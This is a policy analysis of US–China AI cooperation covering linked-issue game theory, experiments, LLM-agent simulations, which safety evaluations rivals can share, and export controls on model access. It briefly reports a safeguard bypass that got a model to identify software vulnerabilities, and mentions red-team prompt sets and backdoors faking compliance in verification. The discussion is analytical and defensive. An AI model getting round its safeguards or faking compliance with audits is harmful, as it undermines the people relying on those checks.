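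Limao seems to reach the opposite conclusion for trade and the environment, where linking the issues promotes cooperation on both if the policies are "strategic complements". But the two economists may not mean the same thing by complements, and Limao's result also requires pollution to cross borders, governments to give it a high weight, and lobbies for industries that compete with imports to be weak. Neither result should be applied to AI just because safety and chips can be called complements.

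### False alarms

Everything above assumes that each government sees exactly what the other did, which is unlikely with evaluations. A low score might mean that the testers withheld their best methods, or just that they were not very good at drawing out the model's abilities. Rented compute is also hard to observe.

Suppose that in each round an honest government looks guilty with probability q on each issue, independently of the other, and that its partner then ends cooperation for good. A separate agreement survives each round with probability 1 − q, so it lasts only if δ(1 − q) is at least the old threshold. A joint deal survives a round only if neither issue produces a false alarm, so it requires δ(1 − q)² to be at least 0.429.

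If q is 10%, sharing alone requires a δ of at least 0.222, the joint deal 0.529, and restraint alone 0.617. The two governments with a δ of 0.5 could sustain both agreements when they saw everything, but now they lose both if they tie them together. With a δ of 0.55, they would still benefit from tying them. Once q exceeds about 23%, the joint deal requires more patience than either agreement alone, so tying them never helps.

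Thomas and Willig (2006) named this problem in *The risk of contagion from multimarket contact*. In Montez and colleagues' summary of their argument, a false alarm in one game triggers punishment in all of them, and if players observe one game very poorly, the losses from this contagion exceed the gains from linking the games.

Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, considers two markets, in each of which an honest firm has a one-in-four chance of looking guilty. If the firms treat the markets separately, after one round cooperation survives in both with probability 9/16, in exactly one with probability 6/16, and in neither with probability 1/16. If an alarm in either market ends cooperation in both, cooperation can no longer survive in just one, and the chance of losing it in both rises to 7/16. With the payoffs of the evaluation and compute games and no leakage,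 a government could expect 4.25 in the following round if the two issues were linked in this way, compared with 5 if they were separate.

Thomas finds that firms can use a joint threat better by responding more mildly when only one market looks bad and more harshly when both do, rather than ending all cooperation after one alarm. In one of his examples, the two markets give false alarms 40% and 10% of the time, and δ is 0.75. Under the best joint arrangement, a firm's payoff after an alarm in the clearer market alone is 136% higher than it would be with separate markets, and its payoff after an alarm in both is 96% lower. For the two governments, this might mean delaying the next exchange after a suspicious test result, but ending both agreements if there is also an unexplained build-up of computing power.

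The method works only if there is enough noise. When Thomas lowers the 40% to 20%, the joint arrangement no longer brings any benefit. If honest partners rarely set off an alarm, a firm can cheat in one market, rely on the other to look normal, and blame the bad result on luck. It will almost never face the harsh response, and that response can only be so harsh.

Thomas's firms at least agree on whether something has gone wrong. Governments may not, because each has its own intelligence and interprets tests in its own way. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) treats such private, noisy signals as the key assumption for whether contact across markets helps collusion. That paper is also about pairs of firms, but the problem is familiar in diplomacy. Beijing might retaliate for an action that Washington did not realize had looked like a breach.

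### More than two issues

The pooled condition extends to any number of issues. The pooled threshold is the sum of the immediate gains from cheating on each issue, divided by the sum of the T − P terms. Adding an issue makes the whole bargain easier to keep only if that issue's own threshold is below the pooled one. Adding a second issue with the same payoffs as evaluations lowers the pooled threshold from 0.429 to 0.368, while adding one with the same payoffs as compute raises it to 0.478. Bringing tariffs, minerals and military AI into the bargain would therefore help only if they were already fairly easy to cooperate on.

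The risk of false alarms is a reason to link fewer issues. If each issue has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm per round, the chance of at least one is just under 10% with two issues and more than a quarter with six. A grand bargain in which any apparent breach ends all cooperation would probably not last long, however patient its members were.

With more than two countries, linking issues can also change how many countries cooperate on each one. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* considers countries deciding whether to link a public good, which each is tempted to let the others provide, to another economic issue. According to the paper, linking them may lead more countries to cooperate on the public good but fewer on the other issue.

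### Where states differ from the players in the model

A δ above these thresholds is necessary for the agreements to last, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Mutual cheating is an equilibrium at every δ, and two patient governments that distrust each other may never leave it.

Permanent punishment is also unrealistic. States more often suspend a punishment, as China did with its mineral ban, than break off cooperation for good. Spagnolo shows that his result for diminishing returns also holds under a milder strategy, in which the cheater accepts a bad round as punishment and cooperation then resumes. The exact thresholds would change, and because a shorter punishment deters less, the figures above are probably optimistic.

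Each state also contains several players. *Linkage Politics* extends the repeated prisoner's dilemma to linked domestic and international games, in which a breach of a domestic bargain can end international cooperation, and a breach abroad can end cooperation at home. In its model, this link can strengthen cooperation at both levels. But a dispute with Congress over chips could also end an evaluation agreement that the president wanted to keep. δ may also change when a new president takes office.

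The two governments may differ in δ and in payoffs. An agreement lasts only if it satisfies the less patient of them, and a government that expects to lose more from leakage has a higher threshold. In *Linking of Repeated Games*, von Mouche and Folmer (2007) find that players with different strengths may all gain by exchanging concessions across linked games. A chips-for-safety bargain would be such an exchange, and its terms would matter as much as the threat behind it.

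The example assumes that every round is like the last, which is probably the assumption that fits AI worst. Cheating on compute always brings 2.5 more than restraint, and there is always another round in which to punish it. If a government came to believe that one more year of unrestrained building would give it an irreversible lead, T would rise sharply and the threat of later punishment would lose most of its force. Compute restraint would be the first agreement to fail. If safety sharing depended on it, sharing would end too, perhaps when each side most needed to know what the other's models could do.

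## What happens when people or simulated agents play linked games?

In theory, two patient players who link an easy game to a hard one can cooperate in both. In laboratory experiments, people do link games, but not consistently enough to gain much. Those who play both games with the same partner cooperate in both more often than those who have a different partner in each, but they also cooperate in neither more often, so average cooperation hardly changes.

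### An easy game and a hard one

In *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), students in Lausanne played two prisoner's dilemmas side by side. In both games, each player earned 135 points for mutual cooperation, 60 for mutual defection, and 45 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting against a cooperator earned 216 points in the hard game but only 144 in the easy one. Some students played both games with the same partner, while others had a different partner for each. Compute restraint corresponds to the hard game and evaluation sharing to the easy one, if leakage is negligible.

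In the working-paper version by Montez and colleagues, the 436 students played matches of at least three rounds. After the third round, a computer continued the match with a fixed probability that everyone knew, which took the place of the discount factor. This probability was 10%, 50% or 90% and stayed the same for each student throughout. Students got new partners after every match. With these payoffs, having the same partner in both games should help only at 50%, where it makes cooperation possible in the hard game.

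Having the same partner in both games made no clear difference to average cooperation at any of the three levels. At 50%, students with a shared partner cooperated 42% of the time in the hard game and 57% in the easy one, and neither rate differed significantly from the rate with separate partners. Earnings did not differ noticeably either.

Sharing a partner did change how often the two games succeeded or failed together. The table shows the percentage of rounds that ended in mutual cooperation in both games, in one or in neither. Each cell gives the figure for a shared partner first, then the figure for separate partners. The last row comes from a follow-up experiment in which students played the hard game first.

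| Continuation probability | Both games | Easy game only | Hard game only | Neither game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 / 7 | 17 / 26 | 2 / 4 | 71 / 63 |
| 50% | 24 / 14 | 17 / 26 | 1 / 7 | 58 / 53 |
| 90% | 46 / 32 | 14 / 27 | 1 / 9 | 39 / 33 |
| 50%, hard game first | 41 / 23 | 7 / 29 | 3 / 8 | 49 / 40 |

At 50%, the two games had the same result in 82% of rounds with a shared partner and 67% with separate partners. Chance could easily explain the difference at 10%, and the difference at 90% is borderline statistically significant. "Neither" also includes rounds in which one player cooperated and the other defected, so it does not always mean that everyone defected.

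The additional failures are hard to reconcile with the theory. With these payoffs, it predicts that linking the games can destroy cooperation in the easy one only at continuation probabilities between about 11% and 38%, and the researchers tested none in that range. At 50%, linkage should have been safe. Two governments that correctly judged themselves patient enough to tie evaluations to compute might therefore still lose cooperation on both.

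### How one breach spreads

The students' reactions to a breach help explain this. Montez and colleagues looked at students who had cooperated in both games and then seen a defection in one of them. At a continuation probability of 50%, 25% of those with a shared partner defected in both games in the next round, compared with 15% of those with separate partners. But sharing a partner also made students more forgiving. Of those with a shared partner, 30% kept cooperating in both games, compared with 17% of those with separate partners. The most common response in both groups was still to defect in only one game (45% with a shared partner and 68% with separate partners).

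A student who was thinking of cheating a shared partner therefore couldn't predict how the partner would respond. Some partners would end cooperation in both games, some would retaliate in only one, and others wouldn't retaliate at all. The theory assumes that everyone expects cheating to end cooperation in both games, so nobody cheats.

Defection in the easy game also spread to the hard one. The *Online Appendix to "Multigame Contact"* reports on students who had just cooperated in both games and whose partner in the hard game had cooperated too. When students had the same partner in both games, 94% cooperated again in the hard game if that partner had also cooperated in the easy one, but only 49% did if the partner had defected there. When they had a different partner in each game, the figures were 82% and 74%. By analogy, a quarrel over a withheld test result could endanger a compute agreement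 that both governments were keeping.

In the follow-up experiment, 128 new students played the hard game and saw its result before playing the easy one, much as governments can see a published chip rule before the next exchange of evaluations. In theory, this order removes the range in which linking the games does harm. With these payoffs, a 6% chance of another round should be enough to sustain cooperation in both games, and the students had a 50% chance.

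The order of play helped in the hard game. Students who had the same partner in both games cooperated there 59% of the time, up from 42% when they had played both games at once, and significantly more than students with separate partners. But across both games, cooperation averaged 60% with the same partner and 57% with separate partners, a difference that could well be due to chance. Pairs who played both games together achieved mutual cooperation in both much more often, but they also had more rounds with mutual cooperation in neither. Publishing chip rules in advance may therefore make a joint agreement more likely to work, but it may not protect the evaluation exchange if that agreement fails.

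Students kept linking the games even when linkage was hurting them, which Montez and colleagues call a conundrum. Practice did not seem to help, since playing both games with the same partner brought no clear gain in earnings even in the second half of the matches. One possible reason is that a player cannot separate the games alone. If a student treats them independently but the partner still retaliates in both, the games remain linked.

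### When one game needs only trust

If AI safety is a stag hunt, where the only obstacle is mistrust, tying it to a prisoner's dilemma may still do harm in both games. In *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2025) found that playing both games with the same partner could reduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and coordination in the stag hunt. It also lowered the players' earnings.

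Players again differed in how they punished breaches. A significant share linked the two games, but many others retaliated only in the game where the breach occurred. The researchers conclude that this limited punishment was too weak to prevent breaches, and that occasional punishment across games destabilised both. A stag hunt is vulnerable to this because a player who merely expects the other to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first.

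The payoffs from the evaluation and compute games can illustrate the problem, although evaluations are a prisoner's dilemma in those games. Suppose leakage is zero and δ is 0.5. A government that cheats only on compute gains 2.5 immediately. If its partner retaliates only on compute, the later losses are worth 2 today, so cheating leaves the government better off. If the partner also stops sharing evaluations for good, the losses are worth 4, and cheating leaves the government worse off.

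If the cheating government does not know how the other will respond, it can expect to gain from cheating as long as it puts the chance of losing both agreements below 25%. At 20%, the expected loss is 2.4, slightly less than the gain. A threat that a government carries out only occasionally can therefore be worse than no threat, because compute restraint collapses just as it would if the issues were separate, and one time in five the evaluation exchange collapses too.

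### Earlier experiments

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In most, subjects played the role of companies, to test whether meeting the same rivals in several markets makes firms collude. In Montez and colleagues' summary, the studies by Feinberg and Sherman (1985, 1988), Phillips and Mason (1992, 1996) and Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2021) lend some support to this idea. Güth and colleagues (2016) found no effect, and Yang, Kawamura and Ogawa (2016) found that contact in two games reduced cooperation.

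These studies differ too much for a simple count of results to be useful. According to the researchers' slides for *Multigame Contact*, some used markets that ran once or for a fixed number of rounds, and others used repeated markets with no fixed end. A threat of future punishment has little force in a game that everyone knows is about to finish. Yang and colleagues used a random ending, but they compared people playing one game with people playing two, so their subjects may have cooperated less because two games are harder to think about, whether or not they linked the games. Laferrière and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every student two games and changing only the number of partners.

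### Why simulated players do better

Linkage has done better in computer simulations. Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, simulated populations of 50 players who repeatedly played two games with each other. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 5 points in the first game or 3 in the second. All players started with the rule of always defecting. From time to time, a player either tried a random new rule or considered copying another player's, and was more likely to copy a rule that earned more.

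In one version, players could respond in each game only to their partner's last move in that game. In the other, they could respond to their partner's last moves in both games.

| Cooperation rate | Games separate | Games linked |
|---|---|---|
| First game (benefit 5) | 74.1% | 87.2% |
| Second game (benefit 3) | 37.5% | 64.4% |

Donahue and colleagues' players had no discounting and no last round, so cooperation was possible in each game even without linkage. Linking the games let more rules sustain cooperation. If a player with separate games cooperates too often after a defection, its partner does better by always defecting. In the second game, the limit is two thirds of the time. Linked players can be more lenient in one game if they are harsher in the other. If a partner defects only in the second game, a linked player can still cooperate there every time, as long as it cooperates no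 more than 80% of the time in the first.

The cooperative rules were also much harder to replace when players could link the games. Replacing one took, on average, about 1,000 randomly generated rival rules when the games were separate and more than 18,000 when they were linked. The rule that usually emerged, which Donahue and colleagues call Linked Tit-for-Tat, cooperates less in both games after a defection in either.

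The main difference between laboratory subjects and simulated players is probably how similar their partners are. In the main simulations, new rules appear so rarely that nearly everyone follows the same one, so a player usually meets a partner who punishes the same way. The students in Lausanne kept meeting strangers, some of whom punished in both games and some in neither. The simulated players also had far longer to discard bad rules, whereas a student played only about 26 matches when the continuation probability was 50%.

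The simulations and experiments also make different comparisons. In their simulations, Donahue and colleagues kept the partner the same and varied whether players could link the games. In their experiments, Laferrière and colleagues varied whether players had one partner or two, and those with one partner could choose whether to link the games. The simulations therefore come closer to showing what linkage could achieve if everyone settled on a common rule, while the experiments show what happens when people have not agreed on one.

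Linkage reduced cooperation in some stag hunts. When Donahue and colleagues included a stag hunt, linkage slightly reduced cooperation where players already cooperated well without it. Basak and Sengupta (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, found a much larger effect. Their players played two stag hunts, one with a higher benefit than the other. In the lower-benefit game, where defecting was safer for a player unsure of their partner, linkage cut cooperation from about 77% to about 19%.

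Basak and Sengupta mainly asked what happens when players have different partners in different games. They placed 100 players in two networks, one for each game, and let them link the games only with neighbours they had in both. In their main test of overlap between the networks, linkage reduced overall cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas unless the overlap was at least about 70%. In two real cases they examined, Florentine families in the Renaissance and staff in a Danish computer science department, the networks within each group overlapped by only about a third.

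The United States and China would be each other's partners on both evaluations and compute, so the overlap is complete for that pair. But each also deals with countries that matter far more on one issue than the other, such as the American allies that make chipmaking tools. The 70% figure should not be applied to these countries, because it depends on strategies spreading as neighbours copy one another.

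Another of their results is easier to relate to diplomacy. As players misremembered their partners' actions in the first game more often, but remembered the second game perfectly, cooperation in the second game stayed at about 85% if the games were separate but fell from 83% to 61% if they were linked. Thomas and Willig described this contagion, and misjudging a rival's compute could set it off.

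### Language models as governments and firms

Newer simulations replace fixed rules with language models that argue and bargain. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of the American chip controls of October 2022. Thirteen agents played governments, companies and other groups, and each agent's character was based on dated public records of what its real counterpart had done. An agent could propose a joint action to a named partner, saying what it offered and what it needed in return.

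The agents committed to 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. Agents playing Chinese laboratories, chip users and the Chinese government did lobby the agent playing Nvidia, but in ten rounds of such lobbying, only one of 370 moves changed an agent's position. When the researchers instructed the agents to reach out to the other side, 37 of 72 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors.

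Le and colleagues call the contrast "a property of the instruction rather than an emergent finding", which is more cautious than concluding that rivals refuse to cooperate until someone makes them. The first result shows how strongly the models associate each actor with its own side, and the second shows that an instruction can override that association. Neither result is much evidence of how willing Washington or Beijing would be to cooperate.

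There are other reasons not to treat the coalitions as forecasts. The agents did not receive payoffs over repeated rounds, so the simulation did not test whether a coalition would hold when a member could gain by breaking it. The agents worked from public records, which contain little about private negotiations, where a trade of chips for safety would probably begin. The case study covered a 2022 dispute that may well have been in the models' training data. In the wider benchmark, a single model that considered all the actors together predicted who would gain or lose from a policy better than separate agents did. It scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for agents working alone and 0.70 for agents that had exchanged messages for three rounds.

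Agents can also get the kind of agreement wrong. In another case, agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership to provide computing power for an American research programme. In reality, both companies contributed, but they were two of six firms that made separate commitments to the programme, and the record shows no deal between them. Simulations like this could still be useful for listing possible bargains, but officials who know what each side would accept would then have to decide which were realistic.

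### From players to states

The students are better evidence than the language models of how people respond to a breach, but their situation was much simpler than a government's. They were anonymous, could not talk to their partners, and earned an average of 31 Swiss francs (about $34). Washington and Beijing could agree in advance to keep chip disputes from affecting an evaluation exchange, or to stop the exchange only for certain breaches. This might prevent much of the confusion about punishment that hurt the students. But the students always learned exactly what their partners had done, which governments often will not, and no student had to satisfy a legislature or a domestic chip industry.

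These differences push in opposite directions, so we cannot use the experiments to estimate how likely linkage is to damage an agreement between states. But the experiments cast doubt on the general claim that linking issues can do no harm. Laferrière and colleagues draw the same conclusion and mention negotiations between nations as one setting where it matters.

All the experiments and simulations with payoffs also left out leakage. What a player earned in one game never depended on what happened in the other, so these studies provide no evidence about payoff linkage. The students who forgave a breach in the hard game could keep playing the easy one for the same payoffs, but a government that forgave a breach on compute might find that sharing evaluations was no longer worth it.

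## Which safety evaluations can rivals share without strengthening each other?

Whether a safety evaluation is worth sharing with a rival depends mostly on what it contains. The United States and China could compare reporting formats, testing software and tests of everyday reliability with little risk to either. They would give away much more by sharing unfixed weaknesses in safeguards or their best methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Letting a rival's testers use an unreleased model is also risky, and an American company may need an export licence to do it.

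### How an evaluation can help a rival

The simplest way a shared evaluation can help a rival is by revealing its result. If American testers report that an unreleased model completed eight of ten simulated break-ins, the Chinese government learns roughly how its own laboratories compare, which may change how hard it races. It also learns that such a result is possible. Developers publish many test results when they release a model, so sharing results gives away the most before release.

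Sharing an evaluation method can help a rival get more out of its own models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". This instruction greatly improved performance on many tasks, so it helps testers find out the most a model can do. It is just as useful to developers, and some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions.

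A report on safeguards can also show people how to bypass them. In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The Amazon report would have been much more useful to an attacker before that fix than after it. Anthropic also says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, which would make the report less useful still, although the company has an obvious interest in downplaying the report.

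Finally, some safety methods also improve performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, which makes it both better behaved and more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation, points out that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also help train that skill into a model. A rival given the scoring method but not the tasks could still measure its progress towards a dangerous ability.

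### What each level of sharing gives away

Of the four levels of sharing, methods vary the most in how much they could help a rival. General testing software such as Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute publishes for anyone to use, would help least, while a tested collection of prompts and tools for getting a model to plan a break-in would help most. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for the two governments to exchange testing protocols and techniques for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. That could mean two pages on how to organise a red team or two hundred pages of prompts that work, so an agreement to "exchange protocols" would leave largely undecided how much each side helps the other.

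A government could reduce the risk of strengthening its partner by sharing its thresholds and scoring rules but not its tasks and prompts. The partner would then learn what it considers dangerous, but not how well the government's testers can detect it.

Rivals can share test results more safely than test methods, because a score alone reveals no technique. A score for a dangerous ability mainly reveals how advanced the model is, and a government can limit this by reporting only whether the model passed a threshold. For safeguards, timing matters more. A developer that has fixed a weakness loses little by describing it, unless other models share the weakness and their developers have not fixed it. Requiring developers to fix weaknesses before disclosing them would therefore prevent much of the harm from leaks, but it would also delay the warning to others.

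Giving foreign testers access to a model reveals more than sharing its score, even if the model stays on its developer's computers. The testers can look for abilities the developer never mentioned, and they leave with a record of everything the model wrote. In a cyber evaluation, that record might include hundreds of detailed attempts at a break-in. American critics already accuse Chinese developers of *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Limiting the number of queries would help, but it would make the test less thorough.

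Access also leaks information to the developer, which can see the visiting testers' tasks and prompts if it runs the interface. If Chinese testers brought their best cyber evaluation to an American company, they might reveal more than they learned. Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes of secure testing environments that keep test data private, which could eventually ease this problem.

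Joint testing is usually the riskiest, because neither team can easily hide from the other how it draws out the model's abilities. The partners may also need privileged access to the testing systems and the models, and could tamper with either. American and British government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, but the two countries are close allies.

A joint test of a model that anyone can already download would reveal nothing new about either country's unreleased models. The teams could practise on reliability or bias before deciding whether to try anything sensitive. Nobody can quantify the harm from information leaked in a real exchange, but a joint reliability test of a public model would probably cause far less than a joint cyber test of an unreleased one.

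### Four areas of research and four risks

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation in each area of research would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. The difference between the first two risks matters to a country that is ahead. A discovery that makes every model 5% better leaves its lead roughly unchanged, but sharing a technique that only the leader had used narrows the gap.

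They apply these questions to four areas. *Verification* means checking an existing claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. *Protocols* are written procedures and standards, including rules for reporting incidents. *Infrastructure* covers shared software and computers, and *evaluations* are the tests themselves. The table summarizes their assessments.

| Area | Pushes AI forward | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
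|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if limited to facts both sides know | Possible, for example about data-centre security | Hidden backdoors that fake compliance |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable with the right topics | No direct route, but states can bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Possible, probably a small effect | Less likely, since all partners can use it | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Misuse of shared computers, or tampering |
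| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Yes, through elicitation | Yes for cyber, no for bias | Little for shared datasets, more for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not conclude that rivals should avoid the latter two. Within evaluations, they see less danger in studying how reliable tests are, for instance by checking whether a model scores well only because it saw the questions in training.

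The assessments are the researchers' judgements, not measurements of past leaks, and they deliberately leave out the benefits of cooperating in each area. This omission matters most for protocols, which are safe largely because they record what both sides already know. An agreement on what counts as an AI incident could make the incident channel work better, but neither country would learn much from it about testing a model.

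Verification may be more useful for the running case. One reason to ask for access to a rival's model is that the rival's own reported scores can't be trusted. If Beijing could confirm that an American laboratory ran the agreed test on the agreed model and got the stated result, it would have less need to send its own testers. The two sides could then share only results, which leaks less information. Researchers have proposed such audits, but the methods are immature, and a rival that helped design one might leave itself a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

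### Topics on which the two countries agree

Sharing an evaluation that leaks little is no help if the two governments mean different things by safety. To look for common ground, Siddiqui and colleagues read their 44 documents (30 Chinese and 14 American) line by line and sorted 430 passages by type of risk and approach to governance. Two researchers independently graded the agreement on each topic, then settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the material differed.

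| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | External audits, licensing, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, information disclosure, controls on inputs, liability, pilot schemes |

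Agreement on risks is strongest on topics that would also be fairly safe to share. Reliability testing, for example, seldom requires secrets about weapons or national infrastructure. Agreement is rated only moderate on dangerous capabilities, which are the main reason a government would want a rival's evaluations.

Sharing evaluations is harder in practice than their moderate grade suggests, because the two countries have tested for different things. In documents from 2023 and 2024, American officials wanted to know whether a model made it easier to build a biological or chemical weapon than an internet search would. A Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. A model might pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a chemical and fail the American one because a patient user could still get help with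 it. If the two governments exchanged results without first comparing definitions, each could easily misread the other's. Siddiqui and colleagues saw the two approaches converging, and this gap may have narrowed since.

In early September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the AI policy institute GovAI, asked 13 people which AI topics the US and Chinese governments could make progress on. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or in Track II talks, which are unofficial discussions between experts from the two countries. All 13 rated 12 topics from 1 to 5, both for the chance of meaningful progress in government talks and for how much the topic mattered to reducing serious risks from AI.

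Both groups thought cooperation valuable but disagreed about how likely it was to work. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and using new AI models to repair vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II and safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

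When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, nuclear risk ranked near the top, as did three related topics: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, controls on models to protect against biological threats, and risks from non-state actors. Kimmel thinks these three ranked well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments mostly want the same thing.

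A poll of thirteen people is weak evidence of what either government would accept. Kimmel recruited them through professional contacts and referrals, and the group with experience of official talks contained no Chinese officials. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating by two points moves the average by almost 0.3. The gap between the groups is consistent across topics, but this adds little because a single habitual optimist would raise all 12 averages. People who give their time to Track II talks also presumably believe that talking helps. The poll is most useful as a warning that experienced negotiators may be much less hopeful than the specialists advising them.

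Some of the poll's topics came from Siddiqui and colleagues, so the poll is not a fully independent check on their work. Neither study measured leakage. Weapons risks did well in the poll, but a detailed test for them contains some of the most sensitive material either government could share. To address this, Kimmel proposes starting with exchanges that require little from either side, about incidents each has seen and what it learned from them.

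Focusing on non-state actors also helps limit leakage. A government with its own expert scientists would learn little from a test of whether a model can guide an amateur through a dangerous experiment, because it could work out most of that itself. It might learn a lot from a test of whether the model can improve on those experts' best work. An agenda could list both tests as "biological risk", so negotiators would have to specify whether a test measures what the model adds to an amateur's abilities or to an expert's.

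### Safer models are easier to deploy

RAND argues that sharing methods for making models safer could strengthen a rival even if those methods taught no dangerous skills. An army is more willing to use a system it can control, so sharing "seatbelts and brakes" might help China deploy AI faster and in riskier places. American officials once withheld from Pakistan a technology for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches because they similarly feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

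RAND also notes that discoveries about how models work internally, which researchers pursue mainly for safety, have in a few cases inspired designs that need less computing power. Those designs help most where computing power is scarce, as it is for Chinese developers under export controls on chips. Tighter controls therefore make a method that saves computing power more useful to a rival, even though they may make an elicitation guide less useful.

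China's skilled researchers might well discover most of these methods without help. RAND accepts this but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. It prefers to start with less technical subjects, such as risk management, danger thresholds and incident reporting. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. RAND concedes that cooperation on even these topics could have some of the seatbelt effect.

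Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would allow more sharing. He argues that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. His reason is that an accident in one country can spread to others. If direct technical exchanges still seem too risky, he would move the discussion to broader approaches to testing.

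This is a sensible answer to the worry about dual-use methods, but only a partial answer to the worry about seatbelts. Suppose a technique cuts the risk of each use of a system by 25%. If people then use the system a third more often, the total risk is back where it began (0.75 × 1.33 is about 1), even if the technique makes the model no more capable. The effect of sharing therefore depends on how much more widely the rival would use a safer system, and for what. A method that stops a medical chatbot from inventing drug doses could spread widely before it harmed Washington, while one that makes an autonomous weapon more dependable might do harm immediately.

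The percentages are also only illustrative. Safety and capability have no common unit, and the two governments would estimate them differently. An American official who fears Chinese competition might put the capability gain at 10%, while a safety researcher might put it at zero. But under Sheehan's test the official still has to give a reason for refusing, which a general rule against sharing anything technical doesn't require.

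### When testing needs an export licence

Two governments that agreed on all of this might still be unable to test each other's models, because testing requires access. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could treat access to a model as an export.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, after officials learned of the Amazon report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before sharing either version with any foreign national, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order applied inside and outside the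 United States, even to the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Commerce partially lifted the order on 26 June. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes a letter that ended the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The approved list contained around 100 organisations, according to reports in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable stayed offline until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic still offered Mythos 5 only to approved partners and coordinated with the government on adding more.

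The order changed little for Chinese testers. Anthropic had included no Chinese institution in its cyber defence programme, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request to use an earlier Mythos model. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave access off the agenda of the US–China talks because they consider it politically impossible in Washington. But the order set a precedent. If Washington wanted to give Chinese testers access to a controlled model, Commerce would have to license them or add them to a list like the one of 26 June. Flying them to the United States would not avoid this requirement, because American rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export".

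It is unsettled whether the law supports this use of export controls. Reddie explains that the rules assume something crosses a border, but a company like Anthropic keeps its model on American servers and lets people abroad use it remotely. Until a court or Congress decides this, a company that received such an order would probably shut off access first, as Anthropic did.

Washington can restrict testing without an export order. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September, and the White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share them with the UK's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them (Politico, cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. In October the British AI minister,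 Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). If a close ally has to worry about losing access, a Chinese institute could hardly count on keeping it for the length of a multi-year agreement.

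The legal position also gives the United States less reason than China to want an access agreement. American testers can examine most Chinese models without asking Beijing, because the weights are open. Chinese testers need the company's consent, and possibly a licence, to examine a closed American model. A mutual access agreement would therefore give China more than it gave the United States, unless it also covered Chinese models before release.

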